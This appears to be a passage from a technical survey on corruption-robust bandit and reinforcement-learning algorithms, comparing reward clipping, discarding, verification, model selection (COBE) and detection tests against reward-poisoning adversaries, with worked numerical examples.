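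*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares bounded and unbounded corruption for methods that adjust a policy directly. An adversary falsifies rewards and transitions in a share ε of the episodes. The natural policy gradient method estimates the value of each action by least-squares regression, then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. If the false rewards stay in [0,1], the mean squared error of the regression is of order ε, so the unmodified method finds a policy within order √ε of the best one. If they are unbounded, the method needs a robust form of regression, and the guarantee weakens to order ε^(1/4). At ε = 1%, the two bounds are 0.1 and 0.32 before constants. No algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order ε.

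Their experiments with simulated robots show the same contrast. In 1% of the episodes, the adversary flipped the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a constant. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid robot, a standard policy gradient algorithm learned about as well as it did without an attack when the constant was 1, 2 or 4. When the constant was 64, the algorithm failed on all six tasks. In a run with a constant of 100, a robot that was supposed to run forwards learned to run backwards.

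Zhang and colleagues assume only that clean rewards have finite variance, so they cannot use a fixed range. With light-tailed rewards, a learner could clip and stay in the bounded case, but with larger constants because the plausible range is wider than [0,1]. Clipping rewards would not correct the false transitions.

### Discarding flagged rewards

Instead of clipping a flagged reward, the learner could discard the round. This works better against crude faults. Suppose two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5, and 50 pulls of the worse one return 1,000,000. A learner that clips records 6.39 each time, which inflates the arm's total by about 294, and it may take about 2,900 pulls before the arm's average falls below 0.6. A learner that discards has only wasted 50 pulls. But this advantage disappears once an adversary knows the range, because a false reward of 6.38 raises no flag and has almost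 the same effect on both learners.

Discarding out-of-range rewards also lets an adversary delete honest data. If it sees the clean rewards, it can push only the best arm's high rewards out of range. With normal noise of scale 1, deleting the highest 5 of every 100 rewards lowers the arm's average by 0.11. Replacing 5 typical rewards with −5.38 would do more damage, lowering the average by about 0.30, but the adversary would have to choose the false value. An intruder who can garble messages but not forge them could still delete rewards.

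When a reward is flagged by mistake, discarding it also distorts the average more than clipping it does. Suppose the learner assumes σ = 1 but the true value is 2. For an arm with mean 1 and normal noise, clipping then lowers the average by 0.002 and discarding lowers it by 0.016, because clipping removes only the part of a deviation beyond the endpoint, while discarding removes all of it. Clipping also always leaves one number per step, so the downstream algorithm needs no changes, whereas discarding a reward leaves the episode's total incomplete.

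Zhang and colleagues' robust regression discards data more carefully. It fits the data, scores each point by how strongly it influences the fit, removes the highest-scoring points and fits again, until the average score is low enough. In the humanoid experiments, it caught a larger share of the false data as the attacks grew, so an adversary gained little by exaggerating. It works on whole batches and can't evaluate a single reward as it arrives.

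### Stopping the run

A learner that halts at the first flag will halt an uncorrupted run with probability at most δ. This may be the right choice if someone can repair the fault quickly and bad actions do serious harm. But it lets anyone who can falsify one reward end the learning. If the first flag comes in round 100 and the learner then stays with its current favourite, which is 0.1 worse than the best arm, it loses 990 over the remaining 9,900 rounds. With clipping, the same false reward would have left a corruption budget of at most 11.77. Stopping is also sensitive to errors in σ. For an arm with mean 0.5, if σ is assumed to be 1 but is actually 2, the first false alarm comes after about 310 rounds on average.

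A milder approach is to change algorithms when the data look suspicious. Lykouris and colleagues discuss algorithms by Bubeck and Slivkins and by Auer and Chiang that start by assuming uncorrupted random rewards, test whether the rewards still look random, and switch to a method for fully adversarial rewards if they don't. They object that the analysis of these algorithms doesn't apply when the data are only slightly corrupted. A learner that switches permanently after a few false rewards loses the low regret it could have achieved, since most of its data are uncorrupted. They argue that performance should decline gradually with the amount of corruption. Clipping fits this goal better because it limits how much corruption each false reward can add.

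### Paying for verified rewards

If the learner can spend extra resources to obtain the true reward, for example through an audit or a secure connection, it can recover from any amount of corruption. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study how many of these verifications it needs. All rewards in their model, including false ones, lie in [0,1], so a range check would not detect the corruption.

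The simplest method from Rangi and colleagues relies on the fact that a false reward does harm only if the learner uses it in an estimate. The learner explores, verifying every pull, until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of at most 1/T. It then plays that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards. The expected number of verifications is of order log T/Δ² for each worse arm, where Δ is the gap between that arm's mean and the best mean. For two arms whose means differ by 0.1, that is about 920 verifications in 10,000 rounds and 1,380 in a million, up to a constant factor. Regret stays at order log T even if the adversary falsifies every unverified reward. Rangi and colleagues also show that no algorithm with substantially fewer than order log T verifications can keep regret at order log T against every attack.

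With a fixed number B of verifications, the learner's worst-case regret against an unlimited adversary is at least of order T√(K/B), which is linear in T. This is consistent with the first result because the worst case involves arms whose mean rewards differ by only about √(K/B), too little to distinguish with B verified rewards. If each verification counts as one unit of regret, the sum of regret and verifications is at least of order T^(2/3).

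When the corruption budget C is also limited, Rangi and colleagues combine verification with a form of clipping. Their algorithm verifies the first B/K pulls of each arm. In later phases, it compares the arm's new average with the verified one and clips the new average if it is too far away. With 1,000 verified pulls and a failure probability of 5%, the permitted distance is 0.043 plus a sixteenth of the arm's current estimated gap. The verified rewards make this check far stricter than the plausible range in the running example, which extends more than 5 to either side of every possible mean. Against an adversary that chooses its corruption before seeing the action, regret is of order K·min{C, T/√(B/K)}, plus the usual logarithmic terms. With two arms, 2,000 verifications and a million rounds, the bound stops growing once C passes about 32,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. Against an adversary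 that sees the action, they outline a comparable result only for a learner that knows C.

A learner with a plausible range for rewards could flag those that fall outside it and verify only those. This would replace the large false values with the clean rewards, which is better than discarding the flagged rewards. But it would leave all corruption inside the range untouched, and the adversary could decide when the learner verifies. If the learner is limited to 50 verifications, the adversary could use them all up with 50 out-of-range rewards. The methods of Rangi and colleagues avoid this because they choose which rewards to verify without regard to the observed values.

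Verification can take fewer queries when each state's real reward is fixed, because one answer covers every later visit to that state. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) considers a supervisor who can give a state's real reward when asked, though each query takes a lot of resources.

### What the reduction needs

Clipping requires knowing the range of the true means. Suppose the assumed range is [0,1], but the two arms have means of 15 and 20. Clipping turns practically every reward into 6.39, so the arms look identical, and the learner may lose 5 per round even without corruption. This mistake is easy to notice because the learner flags almost every reward. Assuming too wide a range is safer, but it loosens the bound on corruption. With [0,100] instead of [0,1], the cap on corruption per round rises from 11.77 to 110.8, so 50 corrupted rounds can leave a total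 corruption of up to 5,539 instead of 589.

The proof also requires light tails, since otherwise clipping can reverse the order of the arms even without an adversary. In the earlier example, one arm has a mean of 0.6 and the other has a mean of 0.7 that depends on a rare reward of 200.5. Clipping that reward to 6.39 lowers the better arm's average to 0.506, so the learner settles on the other arm. In practice, requiring light tails often adds no new restriction, because most work on corruption in linear contextual bandits already assumes sub-Gaussian noise, as Tani and Futami note.

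An adversary may see the noise but must not be able to change the noise distribution. Suppose it can't alter an arm's mean but can choose any noise with mean zero. For an arm with a mean of 0.6, it picks noise that equals 999 once in 1,000 rounds and −1 otherwise. The mean is still 0.6, so the corruption is zero by the mean-shift measure. But the learner observes −0.4 almost every time, clips the rare 999.6 to 6.39, and gets an average of −0.39. Wei and colleagues rule this out by requiring the noise to be sub-Gaussian around the shifted mean. In a real system, this condition can fail if, for example, someone shakes the instrument that measures the reward.

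Clipping limits the size of each corruption, so it is enough for either the number of corrupted rounds or the total size of the corruptions to be small. A constant error of 0.01 in all 10,000 rounds is tolerable because C is only 100. But if every corruption is huge, N(1 + 2b) exceeds the length of the run once N reaches 850, or 8.5% of the rounds, and the bound on the budget is no longer useful. A competent adversary needs far fewer corrupted rounds to mislead the learner. It can make an arm with mean 0.6 look worse than one with mean 0.5 by replacing 1.7% of the better arm's rewards with −5.38.

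If a fixed share of the rewards is false, N grows in proportion to T, and a learner that knows more about the noise can do better with methods other than clipping. In *CRIMED*, Agrawal, Mathieu and Basu (2023) study Huber contamination with unbounded false values. For normal rewards with a known variance, their algorithm achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run, and it works for ε up to nearly one half. Knowing the exact shape of the noise can greatly reduce the error. If 5% of the rewards from an arm with mean 0.5 are false, the average of the clipped rewards can be off by 0.29, while the median of normal rewards with σ = 1 can be off by at most 0.07.

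The learner must clip each reward before averaging. Suppose an arm has a mean of 0.6 and one of its 100 samples is −1,000,000. Clipping the average to [0,1] gives 0, the lowest possible value, while clipping each sample first gives an average of about 0.59. Maity and Mitra (2026) prove a general bound for clipping first. If clean samples lie in a known interval, the average of M clipped samples is off by at most a constant times the interval's width times (ε + √(log(8/δ)/M)). A learner can unknowingly clip after averaging if its logging system stores hourly averages instead of individual rewards.

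Clipping an average is useful as a second safeguard. The 2024 algorithm of Maity and Mitra computes a trimmed mean and then clips it. Trimming makes the estimate accurate, and clipping keeps the Q-table bounded in the unlucky runs where trimming fails. Rangi and colleagues can clip averages because they use a narrow interval around a verified mean.

The algorithm that receives the clipped rewards must also tolerate bounded corruption, and many standard algorithms do not. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of active arm elimination, which pulls all arms in turn and permanently drops any arm that looks clearly worse than another. Even when all rewards lie in [0,1], an adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting the first O(log T) rounds. The algorithm never pulls that arm again, so later uncorrupted rewards cannot correct the mistake.

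Rangi and colleagues prove that an adversary that sees each action can mislead any algorithm with regret of order log T on honest data, using corruption of only order log T. The adversary picks a bad arm and changes the reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls any other arm, so it doesn't need to know which algorithm it is attacking. UCB, a standard algorithm that always pulls the arm with the highest plausible mean, defeats any attack with substantially less than order log T of corruption because it pulls every arm enough times, whatever rewards in [0,1] it observes. With up to 12 arms and a million rounds, it pulls each arm at least 13 times.

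Di and Gu describe the weakness of algorithms that divide rewards by the probability of choosing the arm. These algorithms also magnify any corruption left after clipping. If the learner pulls an arm 1% of the time, a remaining corruption of 11.77 shifts the estimate by 1,177.

Many algorithms also require rewards in [0,1]. The learner can add b to each clipped reward and divide the result by 1 + 2b, which limits the corruption to 1 per round and N in total. But this shrinks the differences between arms by the same factor, from 0.1 to 0.0085 in the running example. An algorithm given only the range [0,1] has to allow for noise with a scale of 1/2, which is 5.89 in the original units, although the true scale is 1. The number of samples needed to tell two arms apart grows with the square of the scale, so such an algorithm needs about 35 times as many as it would if it used the true scale. An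 algorithm that takes σ as a separate input avoids most of this increase.

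## What bounded corruption still costs the learner

In the running example, the total corruption from the 50 corrupted rounds is at most about 589 after clipping. This bound is called C below. A learner that relies only on average observed rewards can still permanently drop the best arm, so it needs an algorithm that accounts for C. Good algorithms that do this have the regret they would have on clean data, plus a term roughly proportional to C.

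### Why some loss is unavoidable

Suppose a learner must choose between two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, without knowing which is which. An adversary with budget C lowers the better arm's rewards by 0.1 every round, which it can do for C/0.1 rounds. During that time the arms look identical, so the learner can only guess and loses 0.05 per round on average, or C/2 in total. This total doesn't depend on the gap between the arms. With a gap of 0.01, the adversary can hide the difference for ten times as long, but the learner loses a tenth as much on each wrong pull. With C = 589 and a gap of 0.1, the adversary hides the better arm for 5,890 rounds and the learner loses about 295.

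An adversary that can corrupt only 50 rounds can't do this. It can make two arms with means of 0 and 1 look alike for 50 rounds, so the learner loses 25. For such an adversary, the argument therefore proves an unavoidable loss of order N rather than N(1+2b). But the algorithms below use only C, and a learner that ranks arms by their average clipped rewards is exposed to the full 589.

### Wider confidence intervals for a known budget

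If the learner knows C, it can demand stronger evidence before it gives up on an arm. Corruption of total size C shifts the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to the usual margin of error. For sub-Gaussian noise, each arm's average then has a confidence radius of

σ√(2 log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n.

Wang and colleagues analyse this method for rewards in [0,1]. The learner pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average is more than two radii below the highest average. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within one radius of the true mean, so the learner never drops the best arm. It keeps an arm whose mean is Δ below the best only while Δ is at most four radii. If the noise were negligible, that would allow up to 4C/Δ pulls. Each pull loses Δ in expected reward, so the total loss is up to 4C per arm, regardless of Δ.

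This is why Wang and colleagues can prove a regret bound of order Σ_k (log T)/Δ_k + KC, in which the corruption term KC does not depend on the gaps Δ_k. An earlier analysis of the same method had a corruption term of C/Δ_k for each arm, which is ten times larger than C when the gap is 0.1. For arms too close to tell apart, Wang and colleagues add a stopping rule that keeps regret to order √(KT log T) + KC.

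Assuming a larger corruption budget makes the learner slower to eliminate bad arms, even if no rewards are corrupted. With an assumed budget of 589 and a gap of 0.1, the C/n term alone can prevent the learner from eliminating a bad arm for more than 23,000 pulls, which is longer than the whole run. If the learner assumes too small a budget, it may permanently eliminate the best arm.

Rescaling the clipped rewards to [0,1] also increases the regret bound. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and 50 corruptions of size at most 1, the bound √(KT) + KC is about 141 + 100 = 241, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the learner divides its clipped rewards by 1 + 2b = 11.77, the bound of 241 holds in the new units, and converting back to the original units multiplies it by 11.77, giving about 2,840. Even without corruption, the noise term is then about 1,660 instead of 141. The term (log T)/Δ grows by a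 factor of 11.77², or about 139, because rescaling also shrinks the gap Δ. If the analysis keeps σ = 1 for the noise, only the corruption term is multiplied by 11.77, and the total is 141 + 1,177 ≈ 1,320.

### Model selection for an unknown budget

A learner rarely knows in advance how many rewards will be false, so Wei and colleagues' method, COBE, runs copies of a base algorithm that assume different totals. Copy i assumes a total of at most 2^i. Copies that assume lower totals learn faster, but corruption can mislead them. COBE is a form of model selection, in which the learner uses the copies' results to decide which assumptions to drop.

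In each round, the learner draws one copy at random, takes the action it chooses, and gives the reward to that copy alone. If k is the lowest level still in use, each copy i above k is drawn with probability α_i = 2^(k−i−1). The copies above k run in 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 of the rounds and so on, and copy k runs in the rest, which is slightly more than half. The adversary must choose the corruption before the draw, so a copy that runs in an eighth of the rounds is exposed to only about an eighth of the corruption. Copy i can therefore guard against total corruption of 2^i while tolerating only about α_i·2^i itself, which is 2^(k−1) for every copy above k, and this limits the regret the more cautious copies add.

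COBE's lowest corruption limit, 2^k, is near √T, since less corruption wouldn't change the order of the regret. For 10,000 rounds, the lowest level is k = 7 if all the constants in the base algorithm's regret bound are 1. Under the mean-shifting adversary in this model, 50 corrupted rounds leave up to about 319 units of corruption after clipping. Copies 7 and 8 allow for at most 128 and 256, so copy 9, which allows for 512, is the first with a high enough limit.

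To compare the copies, the learner divides each copy's total reward R_i by α_i, which estimates what the copy would have earned if it had run in every round. For each pair of copies with i < j, it checks after every round t whether

R_i/α_i + B_i/α_i < R_j/α_j − 8(√(t·log(T/δ)/α_j) + (log(T/δ) + θ_j)/α_j).

Here B_i is the regret that copy i's guarantee allows, and θ_j is the amount of corruption copy j can tolerate. If the inequality holds, copy i has fallen further behind than its normal regret, chance and the tolerated corruption can explain. The learner then drops copy k, which assumes the least corruption, and restarts the others with k + 1 as the lowest level.

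Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the inequality never holds while the true corruption is at most 2^k. In the example, the learner may drop copies 7 and 8, but it almost certainly keeps copy 9. The test also limits the damage from copies with false assumptions, because until the inequality holds, every copy's scaled reward is close to that of a copy whose assumption is correct. The resulting regret is of order √T + C, as if the learner had known C from the start.

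The constants are too large for the test to be useful in the running example. With c_max = 6.39, θ_j is about 1,930, nearly all of it an allowance for unlucky draws. The right-hand side subtracts more than 60,000 from copy j's scaled reward, although even the best arm earns no more than 10,000 on average, so the learner would practically never drop a copy. In a run of a million rounds, the amount subtracted reaches about 180,000 by the end, so the test could at best detect a shortfall of 0.18 per round. The result shows what is possible in long runs, and a practical version would need much tighter thresholds.

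Running many copies is also cumbersome. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) criticize a similar method for this in bandits whose constraints are corrupted. They achieve regret of order √T + C without that method if the learner sees in each round how far every arm would violate the constraints. If it sees this only for the arm it pulls, the corruption term grows to C√T.

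### Progress for tabular MDPs

In a tabular Markov decision process, the learner can keep a separate estimate for every state and action. Regret bounds for this setting use two measures of how hard the best policy is to find. Δ is the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the second-best one. G, the gap complexity, is based on the gaps between the values of actions in each state and is never larger than 1/Δ.

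G can be much smaller than 1/Δ. Suppose the learner reaches some state in only 1% of episodes, and a wrong action there lowers the expected return by 0.5. A policy with only this mistake is worse by 0.005 on average, so 1/Δ is at least 200. The action's own gap is 0.5, which adds only about 2 to a sum of inverse gaps. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, so their bound reduces to √T.

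Lykouris and colleagues gave the first bound for tabular problems with corrupted rewards and transitions. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, then separated the corruption from the main term of the bound. The last column of the table is for 10,000 episodes, C = 50, and gaps too small to improve the bound.

| Work | Order of regret | C measures | Example |
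|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | (1 + C)·min{G, √T} + C² | number of corrupted episodes | 7,600 |
| Chen and colleagues | min{1/Δ, √T} + C² | total size | 2,600 |
| Wei and colleagues | min{1/Δ, √T} + C | total size | 150 |

The table leaves out logarithms and factors that depend on the number of states S, the number of actions A and the episode length H, and these can be large. The base algorithm that Wei and colleagues use for tabular problems has a corruption term of SA·C, so with 10 states and 4 actions that term multiplies each unit of corruption by 40.

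The C² term in Chen and colleagues' bound comes from corrupted transitions, and if only the rewards are corrupted, the bound grows linearly with C. Their method adapts a bandit algorithm by Gupta and colleagues that never permanently drops an arm. In each epoch, the algorithm pulls an arm about 1/g² times, where g is its current estimate of the arm's gap. An arm that looks bad because of early corruption still gets some pulls, and as the epochs grow longer, clean rewards outweigh the false ones. Chen and colleagues treat every policy as an arm, and there are too many policies for the computation to be practical.

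For reward corruption alone, Wei and colleagues credit Jin, Huang and Luo with a bound of min{G, √T} + C, which is at least as good as Wei and colleagues' own bound because G never exceeds 1/Δ. A learner facing only corrupted rewards therefore doesn't need COBE to get a linear term in C, but COBE has the advantage of also covering corrupted transitions.

COBE alone can't bring regret below √T, even when the gaps are large, because comparing the copies itself adds regret. To benefit from a large Δ, Wei and colleagues first run the copies just long enough to identify a candidate for the best policy. Once the lowest level 2^k is sufficiently above 1/Δ + C, the copy at that level plays the best policy in more than half of its rounds, so the learner can pick the policy that copy played most. The learner then mostly follows this policy and occasionally runs a robust algorithm over all the others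 to check that its choice is still ahead. If the lead is too small, the learner returns to the copies and doubles the lowest level. Once that level reaches about √T, it runs plain COBE for the remaining rounds.

### Two ways to add up corruption

When there are too many states or actions for a table, a learner can describe each action by d features and assume that its mean reward is a linear function of them. In a linear contextual bandit, the set of available actions changes from round to round. For this setting, Wei and colleagues use two totals. If c_t is the size of the corruption in round t,

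Cᵃ = Σ_t c_t and Cʳ = √(T·Σ_t c_t²).

Cᵃ is T times the average corruption, and Cʳ is T times its root mean square. They are equal when every round has the same corruption. An error of 0.0589 in each of 10,000 rounds makes both equal to 589. But if the same total comes from 50 rounds of size 11.77, Cᵃ is still about 589 while Cʳ is √(10,000 × 50 × 11.77²) ≈ 8,300. Since regret can't exceed 10,000 in this run, a guarantee in terms of Cʳ gives almost no information. Even with the smaller cap of 6.39 for an adversary that shifts means, 50 corrupted rounds make Cʳ about 4,500.

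Wei and colleagues state that Cʳ is at most √(CᵃT), which would be about 2,400 here, but that holds only if no single corruption exceeds 1. With a cap of c_max, the limit becomes √(c_max·CᵃT), which is again 8,300. Clipping tends to leave a few large corruptions, which make Cʳ large relative to Cᵃ. COBE's bound for algorithms of this type also contains c_max·√T, so a wide clipping range increases the main term too.

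In the 2021 paper, the computationally efficient methods for changing action sets have only this weaker guarantee. They are variants of OFUL, which fits a linear model by least squares and picks the action with the highest plausible reward, and of LSVI-UCB, which does the same for the values of actions in a linear MDP. Wei and colleagues also give algorithms with bounds of order √T + Cᵃ, but these require too much computation to be practical. When the action set never changes, an efficient elimination method achieves a bound of the same order.

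Wei and colleagues give a small example in which least squares fails. There is one feature with a true weight of 1, and the rewards have no noise. For the first 50 rounds, the learner chooses between the actions −1 and 1, and the adversary generates rewards as if the weight were −1. After that, the rewards are uncorrupted, but the available actions are −0.07 and 0.07. Least squares weights each observation by the square of the action, so an uncorrupted round counts about 1/200 as much as a corrupted one. The estimate therefore stays negative for all 10,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the wrong sign. Its regret is about 1,500, even though the total corruption Cᵃ is only 100. Widening the confidence interval doesn't help, because the interval stays centred on the wrong estimate.

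He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, fixed this for linear contextual bandits with an efficient algorithm. It gives less weight to observations about which the model was uncertain. If u_t measures the model's uncertainty about the chosen action, the observation gets weight

w_t = min{1, α/u_t}.

Since w_t·u_t is never more than α, corruption of total size C contributes at most αC to the error of the fit. Noise contributes about σ√d, so setting α to about σ√d/C keeps the effect of corruption at the level of noise. In the example above, with α = 0.01 and a standard regularisation of 1, the 50 false rewards have a combined weight of about 0.56. The estimate turns positive about 590 rounds after the corruption ends, and the regret falls from 1,500 to about 180.

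For a known budget, the resulting regret is of order d√T + dC, where C is the plain sum Cᵃ. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors against an adversary that sees the action. In the running example with five features, dC is about 2,900, compared with a Cʳ of 8,300. dC grows as features are added, and exceeds Cʳ from 15 features on. He and colleagues also keep the noise scale as a separate parameter, so a wider clipping range raises only the corruption term.

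*Contexts can be Cheap* (2022) reduces contextual bandits with randomly drawn contexts to linear bandits with a fixed action set, but adds a corruption term that grows with d^(3/2). In *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) lower the corruption term from dC to √d·C for fixed action sets when the adversary chooses the corruption before seeing the action. They assume bounded corruption and refer to the clipping step of Wei and colleagues for the unbounded case. Di and Gu achieve a corruption term of order dC, which is unavoidable, when the true rewards also change over time and the adversary sees the action, again for a known budget.

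More general models remain harder. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers arbitrary finite classes F of reward functions and obtains regret of order √(TD(C + log|F|)) over T rounds, where D measures the problem's complexity and C counts corrupted rounds. Because C multiplies T inside the square root, the corruption term √(TDC) is about 707 when T = 10,000, D = 1 and C = 50, while an additive term would be 50.

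### When the adversary sees the action

COBE works only if the adversary commits to its corruption before the learner draws a copy. An adversary that sees the draw first can save all its corruption for the copy it wants to mislead, and that copy is then no longer protected by being run rarely.

The same advantage explains the factor K in the bound for bandits. Consider ten arms, nine with a mean of 0.5 and one with 0.6. An adversary that sees the action subtracts 0.1 only when the learner pulls the best arm. All ten arms look alike until the learner has pulled the best one C/0.1 times. By then, a learner that spreads its pulls evenly has pulled each of the other nine just as often, losing 9C in total. An adversary that commits in advance must subtract 0.1 from the best arm in every round, so its budget lasts only C/0.1 rounds, in which the learner loses at most C. Wang and colleagues prove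 that no algorithm can avoid the factor K.

Whether the adversary sees the learner's action before choosing the corruption matters far more when the learner doesn't know C. If the adversary must choose first, regret can stay at order (log² T)/Δ per arm plus C. If it sees the action first, Wang and colleagues show that no regret bound made up of a power of log T and a power of C is possible.

In general, a corruption budget of about twice the learner's regret on clean data is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A pair of two-armed bandit problems shows why. In problem A, the arms have mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. In problem B, the means are 0.5 and 0.6, but the adversary subtracts 0.2 from every reward of the second arm, so the learner sees the same data as in A. If the learner's regret in A is 100 over 10,000 rounds, which is √T, it pulls the second arm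 1,000 times. It does the same in B, where the adversary uses 200 of its corruption budget and the learner's regret is 900, because it misses the better arm in the other 9,000 rounds.

It follows that a learner with regret √T on clean data can't have a corruption term better than C², since the term has to reach order T when C is about √T. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms. Chen and colleagues get the same C² dependence for tabular MDPs when the adversary sees the learner's policy. In the running example √T is 100, and nine corrupted rounds of size 11.77 are enough to push C above it. For linear models, He and colleagues find the same limit. When C is unknown, their regret stays at order d√T if C is at most √T, but there is no useful guarantee for larger C.

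Wang and colleagues also use model selection to get bounds in which C multiplies a power of T, and these can be better in long runs. If 50 of a million rounds are corrupted, clipping limits C to 668. With two arms, √(KT) + KC² is then about 894,000, close to the largest possible regret, while their alternative of order √(KC)·T^(2/3) gives about 366,000.

Knowing the budget would reduce this to √(KT) + KC ≈ 2,750, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Even a rough upper limit on the number of false rewards is therefore useful, because clipping turns it into a budget. A learner that assumes at most 50 false rewards in a million rounds can widen its confidence intervals for C = 668. Its regret is then a few thousand even if all its rewards are clean, but an adversary that sees every action can't raise it much further without corrupting more than 50 rounds.

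## Corruption that stays inside the plausible range

The range check tests one reward at a time. In the running example, where the range is [−5.39, 6.39], it almost always misses a fault that lowers an arm's rewards by 2. Averaging makes such a fault much easier to detect. With σ = 1, the average of 100 rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a drop of 2 is 20 standard deviations. But the learner needs something to compare the average with, such as earlier rewards from the same arm.

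### How little corruption is enough

Jun and colleagues study an adversary that sees each pull and its clean reward before acting. It tries to make the learner keep pulling a target arm, which can be any arm except the best. They prove that a total corruption of order log T is enough to do this against two standard algorithms, ε-greedy and a version of UCB. ε-greedy usually pulls the arm with the highest average reward, but sometimes picks an arm at random, at a rate that falls as 1/t. This version of UCB pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus of 3σ√(log t/n), where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled.

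The adversary doesn't need to know the true means. In a simulation with arm means of 0.1 and 0 and σ = 0.1, an ε-greedy learner pulled the worse arm 9,994 times in 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 times without the attack. An attacked UCB learner pulled the worse arm in all but two of 10 million rounds.

In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) gives an attack on UCB that needs less total corruption than earlier attacks, of order √(log T) over T rounds, and proves a nearly matching lower bound. Attacking ε-greedy requires total corruption of order log T. Zuo suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms.

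These results allow corruption of any size in a single round, but clipping rules out the most extreme cases. Suppose two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.5, with σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds. If the learner pulls the better arm only once, that arm's UCB bonus grows to 9.1 by the end of the run. A single false reward would have to be below about −8.5, which is outside the plausible range, to stop the learner from pulling that arm again.

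But three rewards of −5.38 have the same effect, because the bonus for an arm with three pulls never exceeds 5.3. The total corruption is about 18, none of the three raises a flag, and the learner loses about 1,000, nearly the maximum. If observed rewards could not fall below 0, the same learner would pull the better arm about 240 times, and the adversary would have to falsify nearly all of those rewards.

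Restricting rewards to their valid range therefore makes attacks on bandits harder without preventing them. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025), the adversary can only add fake records with bounded values, not alter genuine rewards. It still misleads the learner with a number of fakes that grows more slowly than T. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) considers fakes that enter the log before the learner starts. Each must lie in the valid range and, if feedback is discrete, take one of the legal values, so a range check can't flag it.

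### When bounded rewards do protect the learner

Bounds on rewards can limit an attacker more in a Markov decision process, because a false reward in one step has to outweigh true rewards in later steps. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary that wants the learner to follow a particular policy and alters rewards only when the learner deviates from it. If the adversary also had to alter rewards when the learner complied, the total corruption would grow in proportion to T.

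If rewards are unbounded, such an adversary can always succeed against a learner whose regret on clean data is of order √T. It doesn't have to know the decision process in advance, and the total corruption it needs is also of order √T, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the episode length H. But if observed rewards must stay in [0,1], there are decision processes and target policies for which no reward corruption of this kind works.

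The proof uses an example with two states and two steps. The reward is 0.25 for staying in the first state, 0.6 for staying in the second, and 1 for moving between them. The adversary wants the learner always to stay. A learner that starts in the first state and stays twice receives 0.5 in total. If it moves and then stays, it receives 0.6 in the second step, and the adversary can't alter that reward because staying is the action it wants. So even if the adversary lowers the reward for moving to 0, moving first still looks better.

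This protection depends on observed rewards never falling below 0. If the observed reward for moving can be −0.11, the total for moving and then staying falls to 0.49, and staying twice looks better. The plausible range in the running example extends below −5, so clipping to [−b, 1+b] doesn't give the learner the protection it would have if observed rewards stayed in [0,1].

The same arithmetic applies to longer episodes. When mean rewards lie in [0,1], a single deviation in an episode of H steps can raise the reward from later steps by at most H − 1. If b is larger than H − 1, the adversary can always cancel the gain with a false reward inside the plausible range. With σ = 1, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this holds for episodes of up to six steps.

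Clipping again protects some decision processes when episodes are longer. With H = 20, b is 5.92. Suppose staying gives no reward and moving leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 in each of the 19 remaining steps. Moving then still looks at least 13 better than staying, however the adversary corrupts the reward for moving. Lower noise also helps. With σ = 0.01, the range for two-step episodes ends at about −0.06, so the adversary in the two-state example fails.

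The theorem covers only some decision processes and target policies. It doesn't extend to bandits, which have no later steps. Rangi and colleagues also show that an adversary that can change both the rewards and the actions the environment carries out can impose any policy with total manipulation of order √T, even with rewards in [0,1].

### A test of running averages

Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a test that looks for changes in an arm's average. They call it a test of homogeneity and cite a 1982 paper by Buishand on rainfall records. For K arms, an average of n rewards gets an interval with half-width

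β(n, δ) = σ√((2/n)·log(π²Kn²/(3δ))).

After each pull of an arm, the learner computes the arm's new average and the interval extending β(n, δ) on either side of it. It raises an alarm as soon as the intervals computed so far for that arm have no point in common. This happens exactly when the highest lower end reaches or passes the lowest upper end, so the learner only has to store those two numbers per arm.

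On honest data, the probability of any alarm during the run is at most δ. By the sub-Gaussian tail bound, the average of n honest rewards is β(n, δ) or more away from the true mean with probability at most

2·exp(−nβ(n, δ)²/(2σ²)) = 6δ/(π²Kn²).

These probabilities add up to δ over all n and all K arms, as do the shares of risk for the widening range. If none of these deviations occurs, each arm's true mean lies in all of its intervals, so that arm's intervals always have a point in common.

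Suppose there are two arms, with σ = 1 and δ = 0.05. One arm has given 100 uncorrupted rewards that average 1, and then a fault lowers each of its later rewards by 3. The new rewards average −2, well inside the plausible range. The chance that any of the first 49 falls below −5.39 is under 2%.

After 100 pulls the half-width is 0.531, so the interval starts at 0.469. If the averages contain no noise, the arm's average after 48 altered rewards is 0.027 and its interval ends at 0.475, just above 0.469. After 49 altered rewards, the average is 0.013 and the interval ends at 0.460, below 0.469, so the learner raises an alarm. With noise, the alarm may come a few pulls earlier or later.

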